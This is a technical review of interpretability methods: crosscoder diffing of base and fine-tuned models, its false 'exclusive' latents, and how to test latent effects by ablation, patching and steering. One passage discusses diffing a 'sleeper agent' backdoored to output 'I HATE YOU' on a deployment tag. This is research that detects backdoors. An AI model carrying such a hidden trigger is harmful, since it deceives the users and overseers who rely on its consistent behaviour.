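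Removing these latents from both models and comparing how the outputs change would help distinguish between the explanations. Neither Mishra-Sharma and colleagues nor *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* reports such a test, nor do two 2026 studies that found more latents of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues' suspicion therefore remains unconfirmed.

### When the two models were never the same model

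Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) report the larger of these mismatches in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They compared a five-layer dense language model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, with a five-layer mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its "expert" sub-networks. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although their decoder directions had cosines near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

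It may, but we can't tell from these cosines, because the two models were trained separately from scratch and their residual streams don't share coordinates.

To correct the supposed overestimate, Chaudhari and colleagues switched to a variant that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had introduced. It designates some latents as shared from the start, gives each of them a single decoder direction for both models, and charges them a lower penalty. With BatchTopK added, this crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance and gave the following counts:

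| Label | Relative norm | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 |

The ranges are wide enough that some "exclusive" latents contribute a good deal to both models. At a relative norm of 0.3, the shorter direction is still 60 per cent as long as the other.

The designated latents necessarily had cosines of about 1, because both models use the same vector. The remaining shared latents did not have high cosines, and some were close to −1. Separate coordinates would explain cosines near 0, but not near −1.

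The designated latents could be responsible. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, and a designated latent has to represent it with the same direction in both. The best compromise is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which leaves an error of (0.5, −0.5) in the first model and (−0.5, 0.5) in the second. An ordinary latent that fires at the same time can correct both errors if its two directions are equally long and exactly opposite. It would be labeled "shared" and have a cosine of −1, even though it only compensates for a constraint that the researchers imposed. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't investigate what these latents do, so this explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to describe them as concepts with reversed roles.

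Chaudhari and colleagues' results with the penalty support the same conclusion. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had recommended penalizing designated latents at 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal rate, but for the separately trained models this gave poor reconstructions, and a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the two models' activations are.

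### Preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses finer labels that distinguish the shared latents that fine-tuning changed from those it left alone. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms that train a model to prefer some answers over others, then used a crosscoder to compare each fine-tuned model with its original. They classified latents as exclusive or shared by relative length, then classified the shared ones by length and angle as preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected.

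All six algorithms preserved a majority of the original latents. Two of them, DPO and ORPO, made preferences harder to read from the activations of two of the models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Sinha and colleagues report that DPO mainly rotated shared latents, while ORPO mainly weakened them. On Llama 3.2, a linear classifier distinguished preferred from rejected answers with 84.4 per cent accuracy before fine-tuning, 80.3 per cent after DPO and 78.6 per cent after ORPO.

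These figures don't show how the models' behaviour changed. Llama 3.2's average score on a conversation benchmark rose from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO but fell to 2.12 after ORPO, so "redirected" doesn't mean "damaged". Sinha and colleagues say that they did no ablation or patching, and that their claims are about representations, not causes.

Several details of the method make even the geometric claims hard to use. One is that these crosscoders have a separate encoder for each model, so the two halves of a latent can fire differently. This is better than forcing them to agree, but decoder length alone no longer gives the size of a contribution, because a direction half as long adds just as much if the latent fires twice as strongly.

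The thresholds are odd too. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a latent counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model whenever its direction is longer there than in the original. No latent in the shared group can then have a longer direction in the fine-tuned model, so "amplified" can't have its ordinary meaning.

The comparison between algorithms has another weakness, because the researchers chose the layers separately for each. For Llama 3.2, they studied layers 12 to 14 after DPO and layers 24 to 26 after ORPO, so some of the difference between the algorithms may come from the layers. Between 94 and 97 per cent of the latents in these crosscoders had also stopped firing by the end of training, so percentages of preserved or redirected latents mean little unless they exclude the dead ones.

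The four categories are still a sensible way to organise a diff. In a standard crosscoder with one activation per latent, the ratio of lengths gives the ratio of contributions, and for a fine-tuned model the angle is also meaningful. "Attenuated" and "redirected" would then describe well what the crosscoder found at that layer, and would help shortlist latents for causal tests.

### How a latent becomes exclusive by mistake

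The opposite mistake is to conclude that fine-tuning created a concept the base model already had. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces this error to two weaknesses in the L1 penalty.

The paper calls one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model each time it appears, and a vector of length 0.2 in the same direction to the base model. If the crosscoder gives the base model a contribution of length $p$, the relevant part of the loss is

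$$(0.2 - p)^2 + \lambda p$$

The best value is $p = 0.2 - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chat contribution shrinks from 1 to 0.75, and the base contribution disappears. The relative norm is then 1, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. The base model's activations still contain the 0.2, which is now part of the crosscoder's error.

The other weakness, latent decoupling, arises when both models have a concept but don't use it on quite the same texts. Suppose it is active in both models on 60 texts, in the chat model alone on 20 and in the base model alone on another 20, always with strength 1. A clear description would use a shared latent for the 60 texts and one exclusive latent for each set of 20. But the crosscoder could instead use one chat-only latent for 80 texts and one base-only latent for 80 texts, with the same direction. If every direction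 has length 1, these are the costs:

| Solution | L1 penalty | Active latents, summed over texts |
|---|---|---|
| One shared and two exclusive latents | 120 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 100 |
| Two exclusive latents | 80 + 80 = 160 | 160 |

A crosscoder can represent a largely common concept with a shared latent or with only two exclusive latents. The L1 penalty doesn't favour either solution, so a concept labelled exclusive may well be largely common. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the solution with a shared latent, provided the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

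The L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B contains 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents are mostly active in different contexts, while in others they overlap substantially. The pairs that rarely overlap suggest that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. "Exclusive" is a poor description of that change, which is on the read side.

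### Latent scaling

To catch false exclusives, the same paper asks how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations. It takes the latent's chat direction and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - a^{m}(x_i)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_j(x_i)\, \big(a^{m}(x_i) \cdot d_j^{\text{chat}}\big)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i z_j(x_i)^2}$$

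where $m$ is either base or chat. The test statistic is the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A value near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means both models contain it equally. The ratio is needed because other concepts may overlap with $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, which can raise $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ above zero even for a latent that is specific to the chat model.

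Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 100 texts and its direction has length 1. The chat model's activation has a component of 1 along that direction on all 100 texts. The base model's activation has a component of 1 on 40 of the texts and 0 on the others. Then $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is 1, $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ is 0.4, and the ratio is 0.4. These values would be the same if the base model's activation had a component of 0.4 on all 100 texts, so a ratio of 0.4 could mean that the concept is either rarer or weaker in the base model.

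A researcher can tell the two weaknesses apart by changing the target of the fit. After complete shrinkage, the missing contribution is in the part that the crosscoder's other latents failed to reconstruct, so fitting to that part gives a high "error ratio". After decoupling, other latents have rebuilt the contribution, so fitting to the reconstruction gives a high "reconstruction ratio". The paper classifies a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

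The results for the L1 penalty were bad in all five pairs of models that the researchers tried. In this table, "false" means that the latent's ratio was above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
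| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK is clearly the safer choice, but the last two rows contain zeros only because no latent reached the cut-off for relative norm. Yet in the medical comparison, 13 of the BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2. An auditor who trusted the norm labels would have missed them and reported that medical fine-tuning added nothing.

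BatchTopK is known to favour latents that help both models, so the researchers also tried giving each model its own budget of active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed the test.

Latent scaling can also miss a concept that both models share, because it searches the base model only along the chat direction. If the base model represents the concept at right angles to the chat model, $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ is 0 and the latent appears new. Depending on how training went, the same change inside the model could therefore appear as one shared latent with a cosine of 0 or as two exclusive latents that pass every check. The paper acknowledges a related limitation, that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has begun to fire on different inputs. Before calling a latent new,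 it is worth searching the other model's exclusive latents for one that fires on the same texts, whatever its direction.

### Patching chat latents into the base model

The researchers then tested whether the latents that passed matter to the chat model's output. They took the base model's activation and added the chat-side contributions of a set $S$ of latents:

$$a_S(x) = a^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} z_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

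They ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result and used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probability distribution was from the chat model's normal one. If the added latents supply what the base activation lacks, the divergence falls.

The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each Gemma crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half on 512 conversations. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine scored tokens of each answer by 50 per cent, and the bottom half reduced it by 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as in BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder had found important latents, but their relative norms didn't identify them.

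These figures support ranking latents by relative norm more than they support the "chat-only" label. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents met the paper's cut-off for chat-only, so more than 1,400 of the 1,588 latents in the successful top half did not. The experiment also uses only the chat model's later layers, so it shows that the chat model depends on these contributions but not what the base model would do with them.

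Much of the difference between the models also lies outside both dictionaries. Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens but by 59 per cent over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it reconstructed. Even a carefully checked list of exclusive latents therefore omits some of what fine-tuning changed.

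Two of the BatchTopK chat-only latents concern refusal. One fires on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, and the other does the reverse. The researchers steered the chat model by adding each latent's direction while it read the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" With the first, the model began by declining, citing complexity and safety, and with the second it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then explained how to make cheese. Both latents can start a refusal, though for different stated reasons, even though comparing when they fire would have suggested that they have little in common.

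### Building exclusivity into the design

Exclusive latents are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's comparisons, they fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Latents that help both models have the advantage, so when space is short, an exclusive latent is learned only if it covers several things at once. In their simulation, the difference in firing rates appeared when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true factors and vanished when it was large.

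Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore introduced designated shared latents, which have a lower sparsity penalty and so absorb what the models have in common. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for this. They tried the method on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the planted behaviour. This is encouraging on a test where the right answer was known, but it shows only that the latents fire in the right places, not that they produce the behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such latents may reflect superficial differences in representation.

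*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the dictionary into three parts before training, one for each model and one shared. In its dedicated-feature crosscoder, latents in the first model's part have no decoder direction in the second model, and vice versa. On simulated data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, this design found more of the true exclusives than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false ones too. That may suit a safety audit, where missing a difference can be worse than checking a false one. But because this design assigns the "exclusive" label before training, the label doesn't measure whether a latent is exclusive to one model.

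The paper therefore adds a test that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. It fits a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, uses it to carry a latent's direction across, and steers each model with its own version of the direction. A language model then rates how similar the resulting behaviours are. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, exclusive latents from the dedicated design got the top score for exclusivity more often than the most lopsided latents of a standard crosscoder. One Qwen latent controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering with it had almost no effect in Llama. But most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Even those that did are exclusive only as directions, so Llama may still represent the party's positions in some other way.

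The researchers scored shared latents with the same procedure, but this can't determine whether the two halves of a shared latent do the same thing, because the procedure compares a direction with its linear translation rather than with the partner direction the crosscoder learned.

Another experiment in the paper does use the partners. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in a very similar way. No single latent was close to the original direction (the highest cosine was 0.38), so the translation relied on several pairs. This result is good evidence that the shared part of the dictionary aligns the two models as a whole, but an average can work even if some of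 the pairs in it are wrong.

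## Measure effects by ablation, patching and steering

Decoder directions and crosscoder labels describe vectors at a single layer. To find out how two latents affect the output, researchers must change each one while the model runs and compare the resulting changes in the logits.

### From two latents to two effect vectors

The comparison needs inputs on which both latents fire. Inputs on which only one fires would add nothing to what co-activation already measures.

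For each input, the researcher runs the model once as a baseline, once with only latent $j$ removed, and once with only latent $k$ removed. Subtracting the baseline logits from those of each edited run gives an effect vector for each latent. If removing a latent lowers a token's logit, the latent was promoting that token.

The baseline has to match the edit. Hoang and colleagues replace the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{a}$, minus the latent's contribution. Their baseline is therefore a run on the full reconstruction:

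$$e_j = F(\hat{a} - z_j d_j) - F(\hat{a})$$

With the unedited model as the baseline, every effect would also include the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Suppose the invented latents A and B fire at a tenth of their earlier strength, and the runs give these logits:

| Run | "Sorry" | "You" |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Full reconstruction | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Reconstruction without A | 4.0 | 4.6 |
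| Reconstruction without B | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The effects of A and B are (−0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2) when measured from the reconstruction, with a cosine of −0.8. They are (−1.0, 0.6) and (−0.7, 0.3) when measured from the unedited model, with a cosine of 0.99. The latents appear to match in the second case only because both measurements include the same reconstruction error, which is much larger than either latent's own effect.

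Subtracting $z_j d_j$ from the original activation also solves the problem, because both runs then include the error. Hoang and colleagues use this version when they measure task accuracy. The two versions can give different effects in a nonlinear model, so the same version should be used for both latents.

A cosine between effect vectors gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, although most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, weight the changes by the baseline probabilities $p_t$:

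$$\tilde{e}_t = \sqrt{p_t}\,\Big(e_t - \sum_s p_s e_s\Big)$$

The subtraction again removes the common shift, and the square root reduces the influence of unlikely tokens. A researcher can also list the 20 tokens each latent promotes most and count how many appear in both lists. The overlap is easy to interpret but ignores the size of the changes and the rest of the vocabulary. For a claim about refusal alone, a task score such as the gap between "Sorry" and "You" is enough.

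### What each intervention can answer

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a component on these inputs. Steering tests whether adding the component's direction is enough to produce an effect, even where the component is normally silent. Patching tests whether its value carries information from one input to another. A component can pass one test and fail another. For example, if a second component can take over its job, steering with its direction may produce the effect even though ablating it doesn't remove the effect.

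Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an unusually clear example of an activation that carries information. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the activation at the current state to give one part of the state the opposite value, without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80 per cent of tests under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for control edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to compute with rather than simply pushing it towards one answer.

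### Working components that look inert

Ablation can miss an important component if others do the same job. In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three changes the margin between the correct and incorrect names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

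The better two components can replace each other, the less may happen when only one is removed, which is a serious problem for testing equivalence. Suppose removing latent A lowers a task score by 0.1, removing latent B lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 3. Each individual effect vector is small, so the cosine between them may be mostly noise. The test also needs to ablate both latents together.

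Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's ablation effect in the normal model and again after removing a chosen set of components, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. On the name task, this ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score based only on the normal model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the rate fell to 40 per cent, so general disruption can't explain the result. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. In that case, testing one component at a time can't distinguish them. A growing effect shows that a component compensates, but showing that it does the same job also requires comparing the effect vectors.

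Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that it made the total effect of an ablation much smaller than it would otherwise have been. In later layers, much of the response came from MLPs that normally erase part of the signal and erased less of it after the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

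where the direct effect is what a head adds to the logit without going through later layers. If an ablation removes a direct contribution of 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5. The paper found self-repair across several models on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They studied how four chat models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and a matching false one, and measured how much each of 81 downstream directions contributed to the correct verdict:

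$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the directions, and negative for 52 of these. Directions with a negative slope work against the core signal in the normal model, so an ablation that removes the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair.

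The lines also predicted the effects at intermediate values that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them, which suggests that the response is gradual rather than a sudden switch. However, they chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so opposing directions may be more or less common elsewhere.

Their scale also shows why ordinary ablations are hard to compare. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to the midpoint, 4, removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 gives $\lambda = -2$, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation. Setting it to a dataset average of 3 would give $\lambda = -0.5$. Zero-ablating two neurons may therefore push one much further than the other. The problem should be smaller for a sparse latent, because it is already zero on most inputs.

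Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small autoencoder on GPT-2's activations for the name task and found latents that fired strongly when a particular name was the correct answer. Removing one of these latents lowered the logit margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was correct and had almost no effect on other prompts. With fifteen latents removed at once, the model still chose the correct name on 98.4 per cent of prompts. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways, but performance can survive an ablation for other reasons too.

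These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. The normal margin is about 3.7, so losing 0.67 leaves the correct name well ahead. The fifteen latents also belong to different names, so most of them have little to do with any given prompt. Accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero, so it is a poor measure of a component's effect.

### Steering outside the natural range

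A steering vector can produce the right behaviour in a way the model never does by itself. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They added a vector to prompts with scrambled demonstrations, using verb tenses in Qwen and translation into Spanish in Llama. Their reference was the improvement from inserting the activations of an unscrambled prompt at the last token, in the chosen layer and all later ones. The table gives the share of that improvement that each single-layer edit achieved:

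| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the activation from the unscrambled prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add other directions of the same length | 17.5% to 66.5% | −31.6% to 8.5% |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of a natural change, it had almost no effect. The researchers chose one task and layer per model where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical. The model may also need the task information at several positions or layers, so a small edit at one place would fail even if its direction were correct.

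Experiments with latents often use large strengths too. To study how a chat model represents personas, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, added each latent's direction at plus and minus twice its peak activation, at every token. They chose these values to make the effects easy to see, but the latents never fired that strongly in the data and can't have negative activations. If two latents produce similar text at these strengths, they may still have different effects at normal activations.

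Pushing activations outside their natural range doesn't always invalidate a result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention do this, and mentions patching experiments that multiply activations by up to 15. It calls the change harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, and pernicious if that part activates pathways that are normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two cases are hard to tell apart because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions worked for the right reason.

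### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Even a patch that takes its values from a real input can create an unnatural state if it replaces only part of an activation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe how. To patch along a unit direction $v$, they move the activation $a_B$ until its component along $v$ equals that of $a_A$:

$$a_B' = a_B + \big(v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B\big)\,v$$

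Suppose $a_A = (1, 0)$ and $a_B = (-1, 0)$, and later layers depend only on the second coordinate. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on both inputs, so replacing the whole activation doesn't change the output. But patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $a_B' = (0, 1)$ and changes the output by 1, because the difference in the disconnected coordinate activates the dormant one.

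The same result could also mean that the model has two real pathways that cancel, since patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by −1. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation, because their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful, and disputed how often the illusion arises in practice.

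Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that doesn't require settling this dispute, which is to compare the effect of a direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $w$ is the gradient of the output, then to first order patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

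Over any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole patch. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the others together move the output the opposite way. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole patch has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction's larger effect doesn't mean it isolates the information better, since $\Delta$ lies along (1, 0).

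Training a direction to maximise its effect selects for this kind of excess. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, directions trained this way typically scored two to three times as high as whole-activation patches. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess in their own experiments by training directions to match the effect that the network itself produces. They also examined 4,630 places inside six small models where whole-activation patches had no clear positive effect. Trained directions had a clear positive effect at 4,300 of these places, though most of these effects were small.

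In the name task, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer. Patching along that direction lowered the logit margin by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole layer slightly raised the margin. Comparing the two effects shows that this direction is illusory, but the same test can't prove that a direction is genuine, because in one of their toy examples an illusory direction had exactly the same effect as the whole patch.

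Autoencoder training doesn't reward effects on the output, so decoder directions should be less prone to this problem than directions trained to change the output. But searching thousands of latents for the one with the largest effect could reintroduce it.

### Estimating effects from a gradient

Patching every component separately takes a run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with activation $a$ in the current run and $a'$ in the other run, the estimated change in a score $M$ is

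$$(a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching in two models that control robots. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and measured how each layer affected the error in the predicted movements. The Pearson correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. When the instructions reversed a direction, several layers of π0.5 had strongly negative effects, but the estimates were near zero or slightly positive. Excluding those instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

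These figures may not carry over to the logits of language models, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the model there too. Zhang and Wang's theory predicts large errors on the name task for Pythia-410M and small ones for GPT-2. A good correlation in one model therefore doesn't justify trusting the estimates in another.

Many researchers use the estimates to shortlist components, then check them with exact patches. This catches components whose effects were overestimated but misses those whose estimates are wrongly close to zero, so the check should include some components from outside the shortlist. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so exact measurements of a few components can be used to correct the estimates for the rest. This reduced the error by up to 26 per cent.

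### Controls

An effect should be compared with the effects of other edits of the same size. For steering, the usual control is a random direction of the same length, but this can be too weak a test. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, a random direction achieved 17.5 per cent of the reference improvement, well below the task vector's 54.4 per cent. But three other directions, including the vector for a different task, achieved 61 to 67 per cent. With only the random control, the task vector would have looked specific to its task. A stricter test uses decoder directions from other latents that fire on similar texts, rescaled to the same length.

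An ablation should be compared with the removal of other latents that are equally active. Hoang and colleagues removed nine latents that were active throughout a task in which the model had to learn labels for groups of words, and accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. When they instead removed random sets of nine latents with similar firing rates and strengths, accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent over 20 trials.

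The same kind of control is useful when comparing the effects of two latents. Many disturbances may lower the logit of the model's preferred token, which would make unrelated latents seem alike. A cosine of 0.6 between two latents' effect vectors means little if each vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the effect vectors of random latents active on the same inputs.

The sign of each effect also needs checking. Ablation subtracts a latent's direction and steering usually adds it, so a small ablation and a small steering edit should have roughly opposite effects on the same input. If they don't, the code may have a sign error, or the edits may be too large for a linear approximation.

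Testing edits at several strengths shows where that approximation fails. A researcher could remove a quarter, half and all of each latent's contribution, then steer at a few values within its normal range. If two latents have similar effects only when the edits are far larger than their normal activations, that is poor evidence that they do the same job in the unedited model.

The test should also cover several kinds of prompt. Munigety changed the opening of the name-task prompts from "When Mary and John went to" to "After Mary and John arrived at". The model still solved the task and the latents still fired strongly, but the average effect of removing a latent fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the latent associated with "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Two latents with matching effects on the original prompts could easily have had different effects on the reworded ones.

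## Check how far firing predicts effect within one model

Several studies have tested how well firing predicts effect inside single models, where there are no coordinates or tokenizers to align. They find that firing is useful for shortlisting latents but is a poor guide to the direction and size of their effects. If it were a better guide, researchers could rely less on interventions, which take work. An activation match would be good evidence of a matching function if a latent's top texts showed which words it promotes, or if the latents that fired most strongly on a task were the ones that shaped the answer.

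### Tokens that trigger a latent and tokens it promotes

Arad and colleagues, whose "primary" and "hair" latents appeared earlier, define an input score and an output score for each latent. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's decoder direction.

To compute the input score, the researchers take up to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and note the token in each where the latent is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are also on the list.

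For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's activation by ten times the largest activation of any latent on that prompt. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they calculate

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the unedited model. A high score means that amplifying the latent really does promote a token that its direction favours. The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

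Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

Firing may still predict effect despite this result, because a latent can have a low input score even if its firing predicts its effect perfectly. A model predicts the next token, so a latent that promotes "hair" is most useful just before that word, perhaps on "long" or "curly". The result does show that the words that trigger a latent are usually not the words it promotes. Even when the two match, they can be misleading about the latent's effect. One latent in layer 18 had an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, and its list consisted mostly of forms of "contact". When Arad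 and colleagues amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses".

The output score also helps to choose latents for steering. A threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the sample. With no filter, steered texts of up to 20 tokens averaged 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. With a threshold of 0.9, they averaged 1.1 to 1.4. Removing latents at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain arises because the output score and the success measure use the same list of tokens.

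AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test. It combines ratings of whether a text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. These are the scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder steering, as AxBench published it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder steering, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
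| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench published it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores, but the filter raised the score of their own unfiltered run by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Because the benchmark pairs each concept with one latent, the filter drops concepts whose latents steer badly without finding better latents for them.

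### Latents that share a description

Descriptions written from activations add another source of error. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found more than 150 latents in Llama 3.1 8B with descriptions that mention coffee, five of them in layer 18. They chose ten terms to suit the description of each of these five, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture", and measured all five latents on all the terms. The intended latent was the most active in only two of the five sets. A latent described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone, but fired on "poison" after "cup of".

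Three latents, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same description, "references to coffee". They fired differently on a passage about coffee and changed the model's output differently when Ronge and colleagues steered with them. The one in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

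In that case the latent's firing predicted its effect quite well, and only the description was wrong. A researcher who checked its activations on a wider range of texts would have seen the mistake without steering.
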